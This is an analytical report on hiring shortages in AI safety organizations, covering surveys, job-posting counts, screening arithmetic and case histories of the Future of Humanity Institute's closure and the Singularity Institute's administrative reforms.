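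The summary also suggests that seniority is only part of what the field lacks. 80,000 Hours says a chief of staff needs a mix of organization-building skills. It also reports that, for jobs outside technical research, several leaders thought a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience could get enough context from a BlueDot course or a fellowship. Good chiefs of staff may be rare more because few people have the right mix of skills than because few have long careers.

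By 2026 the claim had become stronger. In its review of careers in scaling AI safety organizations, 80,000 Hours cites two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker it doesn't name. In both, organizations said they struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts: chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior program or people managers. Outsiders can't check how many organizations answered the grantmaker's survey, or what they were asked, without the grantmaker's name or results.

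If 80,000 Hours' own survey is the 2025 one, the review goes well beyond the published summary, which mentions only one of these posts, chief of staff. The review also changes its claim, first calling these the posts that organizations found hardest to fill and later saying that the surveys identified them as the most important bottleneck to growth. A post can be hard to fill without being the main bottleneck, as the example of the hard-to-find bookkeeper shows.

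Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after an April 2026 search for everything published on the subject in about three years. Zurek finds that operations jobs are among the hardest to fill, and that heads of operations, chief operating officers and chiefs of staff are especially scarce. She reasons that an organization without such a person may be unable to grow, so one hire can make room for several researchers. The evidence for the senior shortage comes from unpublished data and interviews, including five she held with senior operations professionals.

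Zurek suspects a shortage of executive directors and founders but found no systematic data either way. A shortage might also be hard to see from outside, because when an organization can't find a new leader, a researcher may take over out of duty, leaving no vacancy for a survey to record.

### The shortage of supervisors

The clearest account of how a lack of senior people limits organizations comes from interviews that John Teichman of MATS Research held in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. They described plenty of talented junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before supervision gets worse, so an organization may have money and good applicants but still be unable to hire.

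This makes employers extremely selective. They look for people who can already work independently and rely heavily on references from trusted colleagues, because correcting a hiring mistake would use up scarce supervision. One respondent to the 2017 survey similarly said that the bottleneck was more about learning to trust and train people than about a shortage of people who could eventually do the work.

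Supervision fits the strict meaning of a bottleneck better than anything in the surveys, because more of it would let organizations use money and applicants they already have. But the interviewees mainly described a shortage of senior researchers. A research manager can save a senior researcher time, but someone still has to judge whether the research is good. Hiring a director of operations wouldn't solve that, though it could free senior researchers from other work.

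Interviewees also reported growing demand for what MATS Research calls "Amplifiers", people who support research, manage projects across organizations and turn technical work into action. 80,000 Hours published the views of Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, in January 2026. He considered research management a substantial bottleneck, thought the field lacked executives, and wanted more people who had managed and grown teams of 30 or more.

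Teichman describes the interview report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. There were fewer interviews about governance work. At some larger organizations, headcount limits held back hiring even where teams had room for more people. When a reader asked whether the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report had come true, Teichman hadn't formally checked but thought they were directionally right.

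### How much the surveys can support

These reports are not fully independent of each other. The 2017 and 2018 surveys both drew mostly on the same annual forum. Three of 80,000 Hours' own staff answered each survey, as did five people from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and four in 2018. More recently, Kidd guided and helped edit the MATS report, commented on Zurek's draft, and supplied the views in the January 2026 article. Zurek warns that much of her review depends on Kidd, MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. Kidd may well be right, but agreement among these three sources is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate observers.

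The organizations that ran these surveys also have a stake in the results, since a talent shortage is good publicity for them. 80,000 Hours exists partly to steer people into these jobs, and it sent out the 2025 results in a newsletter that pointed readers to more than 300 openings. MATS trains people for the field, and its report ends with a request for donations. But 80,000 Hours also published the 2020 note that the need had eased, which is a reason to think it reports what it hears.

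Even an honest leader can misread why a search failed. The salary may be too low, the job may be tied to one city, or almost nobody may meet the requirements. Leaders in 2017 doubted that money would help much, and one guessed that raising salaries by 50% might improve hiring by about 10%. None of these surveys checked such guesses against what happened when an employer raised pay or allowed remote work. Counts of openings and applicants can at least show how many people want the jobs.

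The general claim that AI safety organizations are short of operations staff of every kind has held up poorly. It depended on two surveys that mostly measured demand, it weakened within two years, and an experienced hirer had never seen such a shortage. The evidence for a shortage of senior staff is stronger. Leaders ranked management near the top in every survey from 2017 to 2019 and again in 2024, and the more recent reports single out chiefs of staff, heads of operations and people who can supervise. Because the sources overlap so much, this evidence supports only moderate confidence that these posts are hard to fill. No survey has asked leaders, in a form anyone can check, whether these posts limit the field's output more than anything else.

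## What job postings and applicant numbers show

Job advertisements are a partial check on what leaders say in surveys, because an organization that advertises a job has usually decided to pay for it. Weronika Zurek, who wrote the 2026 review of talent constraints, also analyzed 3,654 AI safety and security postings, from 540 organizations, that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. 80,000 Hours tags each posting with the main skills the job requires, often more than one, and Zurek counted the tags. She then repeated the count for leadership jobs (349 postings at 142 organizations), which she identified by words in the title such as "chief", "head", "director" and "founder", leaving out assistants.

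| Skill tag | All postings | Leadership postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52% |
| Strategy | 12% (since June 2024) | 27% |

The operations figures are too high because, until mid-2024, the board had no separate strategy tag and filed strategy jobs under operations. If the ratio between the two since then also held earlier, operations jobs make up about 15% of all postings, though Zurek warns that the earlier ratio may have been quite different. Before any correction, about 29% of all postings have an operations or management tag, including 153 postings that have both. Only 43 postings have a finance tag.

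These shares cover the whole board, not just AI safety nonprofits. Zurek could identify 440 postings as coming from nonprofits and 645 from six AI companies, but more than half of all postings fit none of her categories. Only 42 of the company postings asked for operations skills. Her breakdown for nonprofits has no figure for operations alone, but 7% of their postings combined operations with management, compared with 4% on the whole board.

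Zurek concludes from the leadership figures that the field should look for generalists to lead organizations, and that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong approach. The 9% figure for research is weak support for this. Nearly half of the leadership postings lack the management tag, and it's unlikely that so many heads and directors have no management duties, so a missing tag doesn't show that a job doesn't need the skill. The title rule also groups heads of policy, company directors and chiefs of staff with the executive directors of nonprofits. Zurek herself warns against reading much into the low research figure. The safer conclusion is that employers advertising senior jobs ask for management and operations skills far more often than employers in general.

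### Searches the job board misses

A posting shows that an employer chose to advertise. One posting may cover several hires, an employer may post the same vacancy twice, and plenty of hiring happens without a posting. 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks could help reduce the largest risks from AI, so its totals depend partly on its staff's judgment.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), its job board listed an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024. Some of that 67% increase is probably real, but 80,000 Hours says it also got better at adding jobs. Most of the postings were for people with one to nine years of experience. Employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire much more experienced people, but it suspects that they don't always advertise those jobs.

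How much hiring happens privately is uncertain. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, from a newsletter for people who build the field, guesses that 30–50% of paid jobs are filled without an open round, by employers who ask contacts for names or turn volunteers and contractors into staff. A count from summer 2026 fits that guess. Sam Smith, a resident in the Berkeley training program described in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, was working on matching people with jobs across the field. Of the roughly 200 live openings he was tracking, about 110 were fully open to the public and about 45% were not. However, his project depends on referrals, so he will hear about more private searches than most people do.

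Headhunting has become a large part of the market too. 80,000 Hours ran 187 searches for 79 organizations in a single quarter (De Santis, 2026, *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*). Its database has more than 16,000 candidates, yet roughly half of the people employers eventually hired for these jobs had never been in it. Nobody knows how many of the 187 jobs also appeared on a public board, so adding the two counts together would be a mistake.

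Zurek and 80,000 Hours both suspect that senior jobs are the most likely to go unadvertised. If so, the job board understates demand for chief operating officers and executive directors more than for any other role.

### Sixty-nine openings in June 2026

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted openings in employers' own hiring systems rather than on a job board. It found 69 openings at eight organizations on June 17, 2026. Of these, 46% had a senior title and 6% were open to people early in their careers.

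The headline figures come from very few employers. *Coverage roster* (2026), the project's list of organizations, lists 24 openings at Goodfire, 15 at the Center for AI Safety and 12 at Apollo Research. GovAI and Redwood Research are missing because their job pages had no machine-readable feed. *Method & limitations* (2026) also defines "senior" broadly, counting any title that contains "manager", "lead" or "staff", so a program manager is senior however little experience the job requires. This matters more for operations than for research, where someone can be a "research engineer" at almost any level. The snapshot doesn't give separate figures for operations jobs.

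This seems to contradict the 80,000 Hours board, where junior and mid-career jobs dominate, but much of the conflict may come from definitions. 80,000 Hours calls one to four years of experience "junior", while the snapshot treats a job as open to early-career people only if its title contains a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if it asks for a minimum of two years or less. A job that asks for four years and has no such word in its title can therefore count as junior on the board but not as early-career in the snapshot. Only 11 of the 69 openings named a minimum number of years, and the median was four.

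### Hundreds of applicants, few hires

Neither count shows whether employers can fill the jobs, and the evidence on that is confusing. Plenty of people apply. In 2026 one AI safety organization reported 670 applications for one special projects job. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (2025), Siobhan Ball writes that she applied for about 25 jobs at EA-aligned organizations in the first half of 2025 and found that most drew 300 to 400 applicants, with one above 1,200. A hirer at 80,000 Hours replied with lower numbers, between 91 and 137 applicants in each of five rounds.

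Yet hirers say they can't find qualified people. Kairos and Constellation, the two organizations behind the Berkeley program, report that a non-research job often attracts hundreds of applicants, but only 0 to 5 who meet the core requirements, while research jobs attract dozens who do. They base this on their own hiring and on anecdotes from other organizations, and they published it while announcing a program to train generalists. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, an earlier account from Apollo Research, similarly describes far more good applicants than positions in research.

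The best evidence that jobs stay empty comes from Smith. In mid-July 2026 he looked at 27 searches for senior operations staff and found that employers had filled only 7 over the previous six months. Many of the searches had lasted at least four months, and many had attracted high hundreds of applicants. In the worst cases, hiring took the equivalent of one full-time person for several months at an organization with fewer than ten staff. About half of the successful searches were private.

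The count of 7 jobs filled out of 27 probably makes hiring look somewhat harder than it is. A search that began in June had little time to succeed by mid-July, and employers filled some of the remaining jobs within the next month. The count also isn't compared with similar jobs elsewhere, where finding a chief operating officer can also take months. Still, 20 unfilled senior posts is a lot in a field this small.

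### Why a post can stay empty

The simplest explanation is that employers want several things at once. Kairos and Constellation list mission alignment, context and general competence as core requirements. Suppose a fifth of 400 applicants meet each one. If the requirements were unrelated, about three people would meet all of them (400 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2). In practice, people who care about AI risk tend to know more about it, which raises the number. Requiring long experience as well lowers it again, because the available candidates are mostly committed juniors and seniors without that commitment, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The combined requirements also largely explain why the 0 to 5 is lower than the roughly ten highly skilled candidates per opening in Abraham Rowe's experience, since being "highly skilled" is a less demanding test than meeting all three.

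Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, defended employers' high hiring bar in a February 2026 discussion, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. He said that applicants with great credentials often lack the context and particular skills a job requires, and that organizations struggle to manage more people. The person who started the discussion replied that employers behave this way when they have plenty of applicants. They said a desperate employer would hire a strong candidate who didn't quite fit and train them, as technology companies did during the pandemic.

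That reply is partly persuasive, but training takes up managers' time, which Barnes says organizations lack. His point about management better explains why organizations create few jobs than why advertised jobs stay empty. It applies least to senior operations posts, because the person hired would add to the organization's capacity to manage.

Getting many applications doesn't show that an employer has raised its standards, either. One EA employer got 52 applicants for a product manager job, then 113 for a similar job that some non-EA job boards listed. It said its bar had hardly changed. Sometimes the bar may be unclear. Smith found that many of the people running searches for senior operations staff were fairly junior and had never done the work, and candidates in these rounds often say they couldn't tell what the criteria were.

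### Finding five people among 400

Employers may also be rejecting people they would have wanted. Suppose that 400 people apply for a job and 5 are suitable. The first screen is a good one, passing 80% of the suitable applicants and only 5% of the rest. The shortlist then has about 24 names:

- 5 × 0.80 = 4 suitable people
- 395 × 0.05 ≈ 20 unsuitable people

Five out of six people on the shortlist are unsuitable, even though the screen classified roughly 95% of all applicants correctly. Unsuitable applicants outnumber suitable ones by 79 to 1, so even a small error rate among them puts many of them on the shortlist. A hirer who interviews ten of the 24 shortlisted applicants at random will meet one or two who could do the job, and may well conclude that the field has no talent.

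An employer can learn almost nothing about the pool from the length of the shortlist. If none of the 400 applicants were suitable, the same screen would still pass 20 of them. A second, equally accurate test with unrelated errors would leave about three suitable people and one unsuitable one. It would also reject another suitable candidate, and the two stages together would reject 36% of the suitable applicants.

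With five suitable applicants, though, random error is unlikely to leave the post empty, because the chance that the first screen rejects all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If only one applicant is suitable, the chance of rejecting that person is 20% at the first stage and 36% over both stages. Random screening errors therefore explain an unfilled post only where suitable people are very rare.

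Screening errors are more dangerous when they affect several suitable applicants for the same reason. If the only five suitable applicants come from outside the field, a screener who looks for familiar employers or fellowships on a CV could reject all of them, and the hirer would have no way of noticing. Time pressure makes such shortcuts tempting, since reading 400 applications at five minutes each takes 33 hours.

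Real screens are probably less accurate than the one in the example. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) analyzed a software engineer hiring round with 85 applicants and found that traditional qualifications had almost no correlation with who got an offer. Screening on qualifications would have rejected some of the people CEA ended up wanting. But this was one round for a technical job, and an offer doesn't show that someone will do the job well. A commenter on Ball's post pointed out that even the SAT, the US college admissions test, isn't precise enough to pick out the single best student in a good-sized group, and it has far more questions than any hiring process.

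### AI-written applications, pay and location

AI-written applications help explain the high totals. Hirers interviewed in 2026 described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be believable, and one recruiter met applicants who couldn't talk about the experience on their CVs. Low-effort applications are not entirely new. A commenter on Ball's post said that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications in her largest example were worthless, but didn't explain how they knew.

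These applications make suitable people harder to find, though they don't remove any from the pool. If the employer in the example received 400 machine-written applications on top of the original 400, and 5% of the added ones passed the screen, the shortlist would grow from 24 to 44 with the same four suitable people on it. If AI made the applications more convincing, more than 5% would pass. An employer that tightened its screen in response would probably reject some of the four suitable people.

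Pay and location could also shrink the pool by ruling out people who are otherwise suitable. A staff member of Animal Advocacy Careers, which runs a job board for animal charities, told Ball that organizations struggle to find people at the right level of seniority who can legally work in the country and will accept the salary. The board had to repost 18% of about 380 "high-impact" jobs between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of its other jobs. This comparison is partly circular because the board's definition of "high-impact" included jobs that needed scarce skills. Reposting is still a useful sign of a failed search, but nobody has published a similar figure for AI safety.

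A high hiring bar seems to be the main reason senior operations jobs stay unfilled, because the other explanations depend on it. Screening errors leave a post empty mostly when very few people qualify, AI-written applications only make those people harder to find, and pay or visa limits matter most when the next candidate on the list isn't acceptable. It is much less clear how high a bar the work requires.

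### Records that would settle it

Employers already have most of the information needed to separate these explanations. For each vacancy, they would need to publish when the search began, whether it was public, how many people passed each stage, and whether it ended in a hire. The data would also need to include searches that are still open, with their starting dates, because otherwise the average length would cover only the searches that succeeded. These figures could be compared with those for research jobs at the same organizations and for operations jobs at ordinary nonprofits of similar size.

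Data on job offers would show how pay and location affect hiring. If candidates often turn jobs down over salary, or withdraw when they learn they must move to Berkeley, an employer could pay more or allow remote work and see whether the next search goes faster.

To measure screening errors, an employer could give the work test to 30 randomly chosen applicants it had rejected at the first stage, without telling the graders which ones they are. If several do well, the screen is discarding good people. If none do, the pool probably has few people who meet that employer's standards, though a sample of 30 from several hundred could easily miss one or two good candidates. Checking the standards themselves takes longer, because the employer would have to hire some people who fall short on context, for example, and compare their work a year later with that of colleagues who had it from the start.

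Kairos is building a shared directory, Talent Commons, that could supply some of this information. Organizations would use it to pool data on applicants who consent, and Kairos is preparing an early pilot with MATS and Constellation. If the directory also recorded who eventually hired each person, it would show whether applicants whom one organization rejected later got similar jobs at another.

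## Organizations helped or harmed by how they were run

Case histories can show what happens to an organization's work when its administration goes wrong. Surveys and hiring data can't show this, though they can suggest that operations jobs are hard to fill. Staff at only a few organizations have written openly about their troubles. Two of the most candid accounts concern the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

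### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 as a three-year project within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. It lasted 19 years and did some of the first academic research on human extinction, AI safety and AI governance. Shortly before the pandemic it had about 40 staff and a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

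FHI never spent a large part of that grant. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) blames the faculty, which had little capacity to process new appointments and froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires and describes the final years as a gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. It took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

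Oxford has said very little in public about why it closed the institute. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. In a statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, the university called the decision "difficult" but again gave no reason. Bostrom told Ough, who interviewed former staff for the history *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that the university said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

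If Bostrom's account is right, both sides agree that administration was the problem but disagree about who caused it. Former staff also disagreed about this in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Carrick Flynn, who dealt with the 308 emails, wrote that Oxford killed FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked in FHI's administration for four years from 2011, thought the biggest cause was probably Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship with the faculty.

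Ó hÉigeartaigh had some evidence for this. When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything. Ó hÉigeartaigh started meeting him once a month to go through FHI's plans, and found that FHI could carry out nearly all of them, sometimes by following a process it had been ignoring. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts this approach would still have worked in the later years, when both sides had become more hostile.

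Some of the friction between FHI and the university was over small things. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly charge. Other disputes were more serious. According to Ough, FHI staff asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and this was poorly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's program for young researchers, resigned with a letter describing Bostrom as a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

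In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist. The hiring freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public, so the controversy can't explain it. The controversy could have made the institute harder to save, although the university told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

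The effect on FHI's work is easier to establish than who was to blame. Jan Kulveit led a COVID-19 forecasting project there during the first wave and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered the money, but accepting it through the university was too difficult, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. FHI also lost lead researchers and most of its junior ones during the freeze. It had money and people who wanted to work there, but administration was a bottleneck that kept it from hiring them.

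More operations staff might not have helped FHI much, though. Those it had were already very capable, and they were working dangerous hours. Tanya Singh sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day. Flynn, who was there, confirmed that this was no exaggeration and wrote that such sacrifices later had terrible consequences for people's health, families and sometimes careers. Ó hÉigeartaigh disliked the habit of praising people for these hours when managers could have fixed the cause. When Singh left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

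FHI did not control its own hiring or money, and its director was unwilling to spend time on the people who did. Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics and never properly replaced its informal early structure as it grew. Senior staff discussed letting Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive took over management. They also considered moving to another department or leaving Oxford, but they valued the Oxford name, and none of these plans went ahead. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

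### The Singularity Institute's repairs

The Singularity Institute was an independent nonprofit, so no parent organization was responsible for its problems, which were basic. In May 2012, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of it. The part about the organization, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, mentions a 2009 theft of $118,803, about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. Karnofsky considered a theft that large a major failure of hiring or internal controls.

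The institute had already begun to improve. Amy Willey Labenz joined in December 2009. She told 80,000 Hours that she gave up a job as an attorney because colleagues had persuaded her that working on operations there was the most valuable thing she could do. She set up a functioning board that met monthly from February 2010, started monthly financial reports in December 2010, and helped cancel programs that cost more than they seemed to be worth.

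Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November, with no management experience. He answered Karnofsky with a long list of what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a comprehensive donor database, where previously it had a broken one or none. It was working with its accountant to follow recommendations it had previously ignored, and was looking for a good bookkeeper. It had combined its bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly. Before the theft came to light, one contractor had held the relevant access without adequate checks. Muehlhauser said the list showed only that the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level.

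Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, disagreed about why the improvements had taken so long. Yudkowsky wrote that they could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser replied that many had cost very little. For example, he wrote a list of the institute's research problems in 16 hours, and he said that tasks such as tracking expenses and monitoring funds came straight out of *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisors, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

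Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant something else. He had known he couldn't run the organization, the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either, and the money had kept the institute going until it could take a chance on Muehlhauser. On this account, the institute lacked someone who would take responsibility for using specialist knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself, most of which a beginner could look up.

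GiveWell (2011) recorded that the chief operating officer earned about $50,000 a year, so the money stolen because of weak controls would have paid her for more than two years. The institute later won court judgments for much of the sum, but a judgment doesn't guarantee repayment. Weak administration also discouraged donors. Karnofsky wrote that he would be extremely wary of backing an organization that seemed so poorly run, even if he fully accepted its mission. Muehlhauser admitted that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

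It is much less clear that the repairs improved the research. Muehlhauser expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined, but better bookkeeping may have had little to do with that. He had also changed how the institute produced papers, drafting them with remote collaborators under his direction. He was six months into the job, and he compared his record with his predecessors' in the same discussion in which he asked for donations. But Karnofsky, an outside critic with no reason to flatter the institute, also had a generally positive impression of the new leadership.

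### An outside operations team for university groups

FHI's trouble with small purchases and contractors is common in universities. When a donor funds a research group, the university usually holds the money and decides how the group can spend it. Andrew Critch founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in 2017 to work around this. BERI is a separate charity, so a donor can fund it directly, and it can then hire contractors or buy equipment for the group without going through the university.

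The first major client of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) describes a $403,890 grant for BERI's work with the center. Open Philanthropy had the impression that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI had already helped the center with web development and events, and expected that it might later hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators for the center.

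BERI later opened its services to other groups for free. *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* puts BERI's total support at more than $6 million across Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and other universities, and gives software, food and access to an Uber account as common examples of what it provides. A researcher who has to fight for each of these small things loses time, and a group that can't quickly hire an engineer may have to drop a project.

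The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) works best where the university is slow but not hostile. As an outside charity, it can pay for an engineer, but it can't give anyone a university post, raise a university salary or overrule a faculty that has stopped hiring. FHI was one of the groups BERI supported, according to BERI's *Mission* (2021), but it still closed.

Donors clearly value BERI's service. By July 2022 they had given it more than $12 million, over half of it from the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The donations don't show how much more research the groups did with BERI's help. Since BERI chooses among applicants, it could compare groups it narrowly accepted with groups it narrowly rejected, for example on how long each took to hire an engineer.

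### Four mistakes in the first year

A nonprofit operator who had spent 12 years setting up young organizations in other sectors described four common first-year mistakes on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026:

1. The founders put off governance. They have no board, no basic policies and no agreement on who decides what, until a funder or a conflict forces the question.
2. They neglect dull foundations such as data protection, financial controls and records of decisions, which an organization may need before it can legally take money or hire.
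3. They have no regular rhythm of meetings, so all coordination goes through the founder.
4. They hire for the most visible gap. A researcher who founds an organization often needs someone to run operations first, so that the founder can return to research.

The operator was new to AI safety, had no cases from the field, and asked readers for corrections. The Singularity Institute fits the list well, except that it made the first three mistakes for about a decade. It had no functioning board until 2010, its financial controls failed, and Muehlhauser found that the staff hardly worked together. The fourth mistake is harder to judge, because the institute hired a chief operating officer late but she didn't fix everything alone.

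FHI fits the operator's list less neatly. Oxford supplied its legal and financial foundations, and FHI had good operations staff. Cotton-Barratt's complaints about delegation and communication resemble the third mistake, but Sandberg says having very few planning meetings helped make FHI what it was. Meetings that would have helped 40 people might only have hindered the original four. The list also omits managing a host institution, which was FHI's biggest problem.

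It also doesn't cover dependence on one donor. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several EA projects, had relied on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. Its lessons, quoted in a discussion of *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”*, include minimum runway requirements and safeguards against projects running out of money in a disorderly way. A commenter pointed out that an honest FTX would still have been a risky donor, because cryptocurrency prices were falling anyway. The organizations now expanding with Coefficient Giving's money have a steadier donor, but many depend on it just as heavily.

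Few of those organizations have published anything as frank about their own growth. FHI's staff wrote their account when they no longer had an institute to protect, while an organization applying for its next grant has good reason to keep its mistakes private.

### What would have happened otherwise

We can't test whether FHI would have survived under a more diplomatic director. The closest comparison is with two organizations that faced the same Oxford faculty. The Global Priorities Institute also studied large, long-term questions and outlasted FHI, so the faculty's rules didn't make survival impossible. But Ough describes it as less eccentric and more recognizably academic, which may have protected it more than better administration did. GovAI began as a team inside FHI, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and has done well since. It may also have benefited because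 its subject, AI policy, attracted far more money and attention after it left.

The people giving these accounts also have reputations to protect. Sandberg wrote about his own institute and says his report is neither unbiased nor complete. Ó hÉigeartaigh judged a period that included his own successes. The faculty chair whom FHI staff blamed for worsening relations declined to speak to Ough. The most believable claims are therefore the ones that go against the speaker's interest, such as Sandberg's admission about university politics and Muehlhauser's about donations.

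The available histories are also biased toward organizations that survived. One commenter on Muehlhauser's list guessed that the Singularity Institute had been run much worse than the typical surviving nonprofit, but about as well as the average nonprofit that gets started. The commenter thought most of the others fail early because they don't find a donor like Peter Thiel to keep them going. If so, the organizations that bad administration harmed most are the least likely to have left a record of it.

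## Status and pay compared with research

In 2024, Peter Wildeford urged more people to take up operations and management, and his complaint was partly about status. He had seen people with obvious operational strengths insist on doing research until they had clearly failed at it. Other people who call operations undervalued mean that it pays too little, or that few programs train anyone for it. A job can have one of these problems without the others. For example, a finance director may earn a good salary but never be thanked, while a program manager with grateful colleagues may have found no way into the field except through a friend. Whether the work is as valuable as research is a separate question, and the answer varies by job.

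### Why operations gets less credit

Operations staff often say that colleagues notice their work only when it goes wrong. *Operations in AI Safety* (Zijdel, 2025), by the program and operations manager of the incubator Catalyze Impact, gives the example of catering, where nobody thanks the person who gets the food order right but a guest who can eat only the breadsticks will complain. In small organizations the operations person often also works alone, so Zijdel thinks operations staff need to be able to recognize their own value.

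Good operations work is harder to notice than good research. Payroll has a known correct result, so a perfect month looks just like the one before, while a researcher starts with no result and any finding looks like a gain.

Researchers also have more work they can show outsiders. In its advertisement *Research Engineer*, FAR.AI promises to credit engineers as authors on papers, including those who mainly write code and run experiments. The recruiters who find those engineers aren't listed as authors. 80,000 Hours says that research often gets more acclaim than operations or strategy, especially outside the organization, and that managers can't easily point to work that shows their judgment. This affects managers' careers as well as their pride, because another employer can read a researcher's papers but has to rely on what a manager or referee says about how well a team ran.

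Ryan Kidd of MATS offers another, historical explanation in *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025). He argues that the people who started effective altruism and the related rationalist movement were mostly academics and individual technology workers, who admired original ideas and careful reasoning more than building companies or coordinating people. He says the organizations that grew out of these movements kept that preference. Kidd is mainly defending founders and people who run training programs, and he acknowledges a conflict of interest because he holds both roles. He also calls many of his points "hot takes".

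A commenter on *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* noticed the same difference after moving from EA into technology startups, where people often say that execution matters far more than ideas. Another commenter suggested that this is because a startup can quickly find out whether its plan works by trying to sell its product, while a nonprofit gets much weaker feedback and has to think more carefully beforehand. That is a sensible reason for AI safety organizations to prize good strategic thinking, but not a reason to think less of the people who run hiring rounds.

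The usual argument for operations, that an assistant saves a researcher's time, may contribute to the problem. It implies that the researcher's hour is worth more than the assistant's, and colleagues can easily start treating that as a judgment of the person. *Some problems in operations at EA orgs* summarizes an April 2022 brainstorm at which operations staff from roughly 8 to 12 organizations complained about this assumption. Lack of respect was one of their four main themes. Employers had left some of them out of retreats and strategic decisions, or assumed that they had no interest in the organization's subject. Others felt they were always on call, or had to do tedious jobs for which they were overqualified, and one group drew Sisyphus pushing his rock next to a note about refilling the coffee.

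The brainstorm can't show how common these experiences were, because its purpose was to find problems, its counts were estimates, and community-building organizations were overrepresented. The summary says that EA organizations may be no worse than other employers.

### Appreciated inside, invisible outside

Some operations staff, however, report that their colleagues value their work. Eli Nathan, who wrote *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* after a year in the work, found that operations staff were highly appreciated within EA and at its organizations. Nathan attributed the low status to society at large, since people outside the movement generally assumed the job was a step toward something else. Zijdel, who warns about the lack of applause, also says that the team "will love you for it".

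These accounts are compatible with the complaints from the brainstorm, because colleagues can be grateful to an office manager and still forget to invite her to the meeting about moving the office. In the 2021 *AMA*, Martin Fukui of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that many people see operations work as easy. He recommended explaining to staff how their tasks affect the result. For example, if nobody prepares the template for an invitation, the invitations go out late and the event is at risk. Another participant described easy ways to include operations staff, such as weekly meetings of all team leads and a chat channel where anyone can ask for help from people in other specialties.

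Judging by their budgets, EA organizations may value operations more than most charities do, even if their operations staff would like more respect. In a discussion under *Some problems in operations at EA orgs*, an outsider found it strange that people with two years' experience in EA had assistants to read their email, when senior company executives answered their own. An operations worker replied that ordinary US nonprofits are under pressure to keep administrative spending low, partly because Charity Navigator, which rates charities, has scored them on it. One way to keep it low is to shift paperwork onto program staff. EA organizations are freer to hire someone for it.

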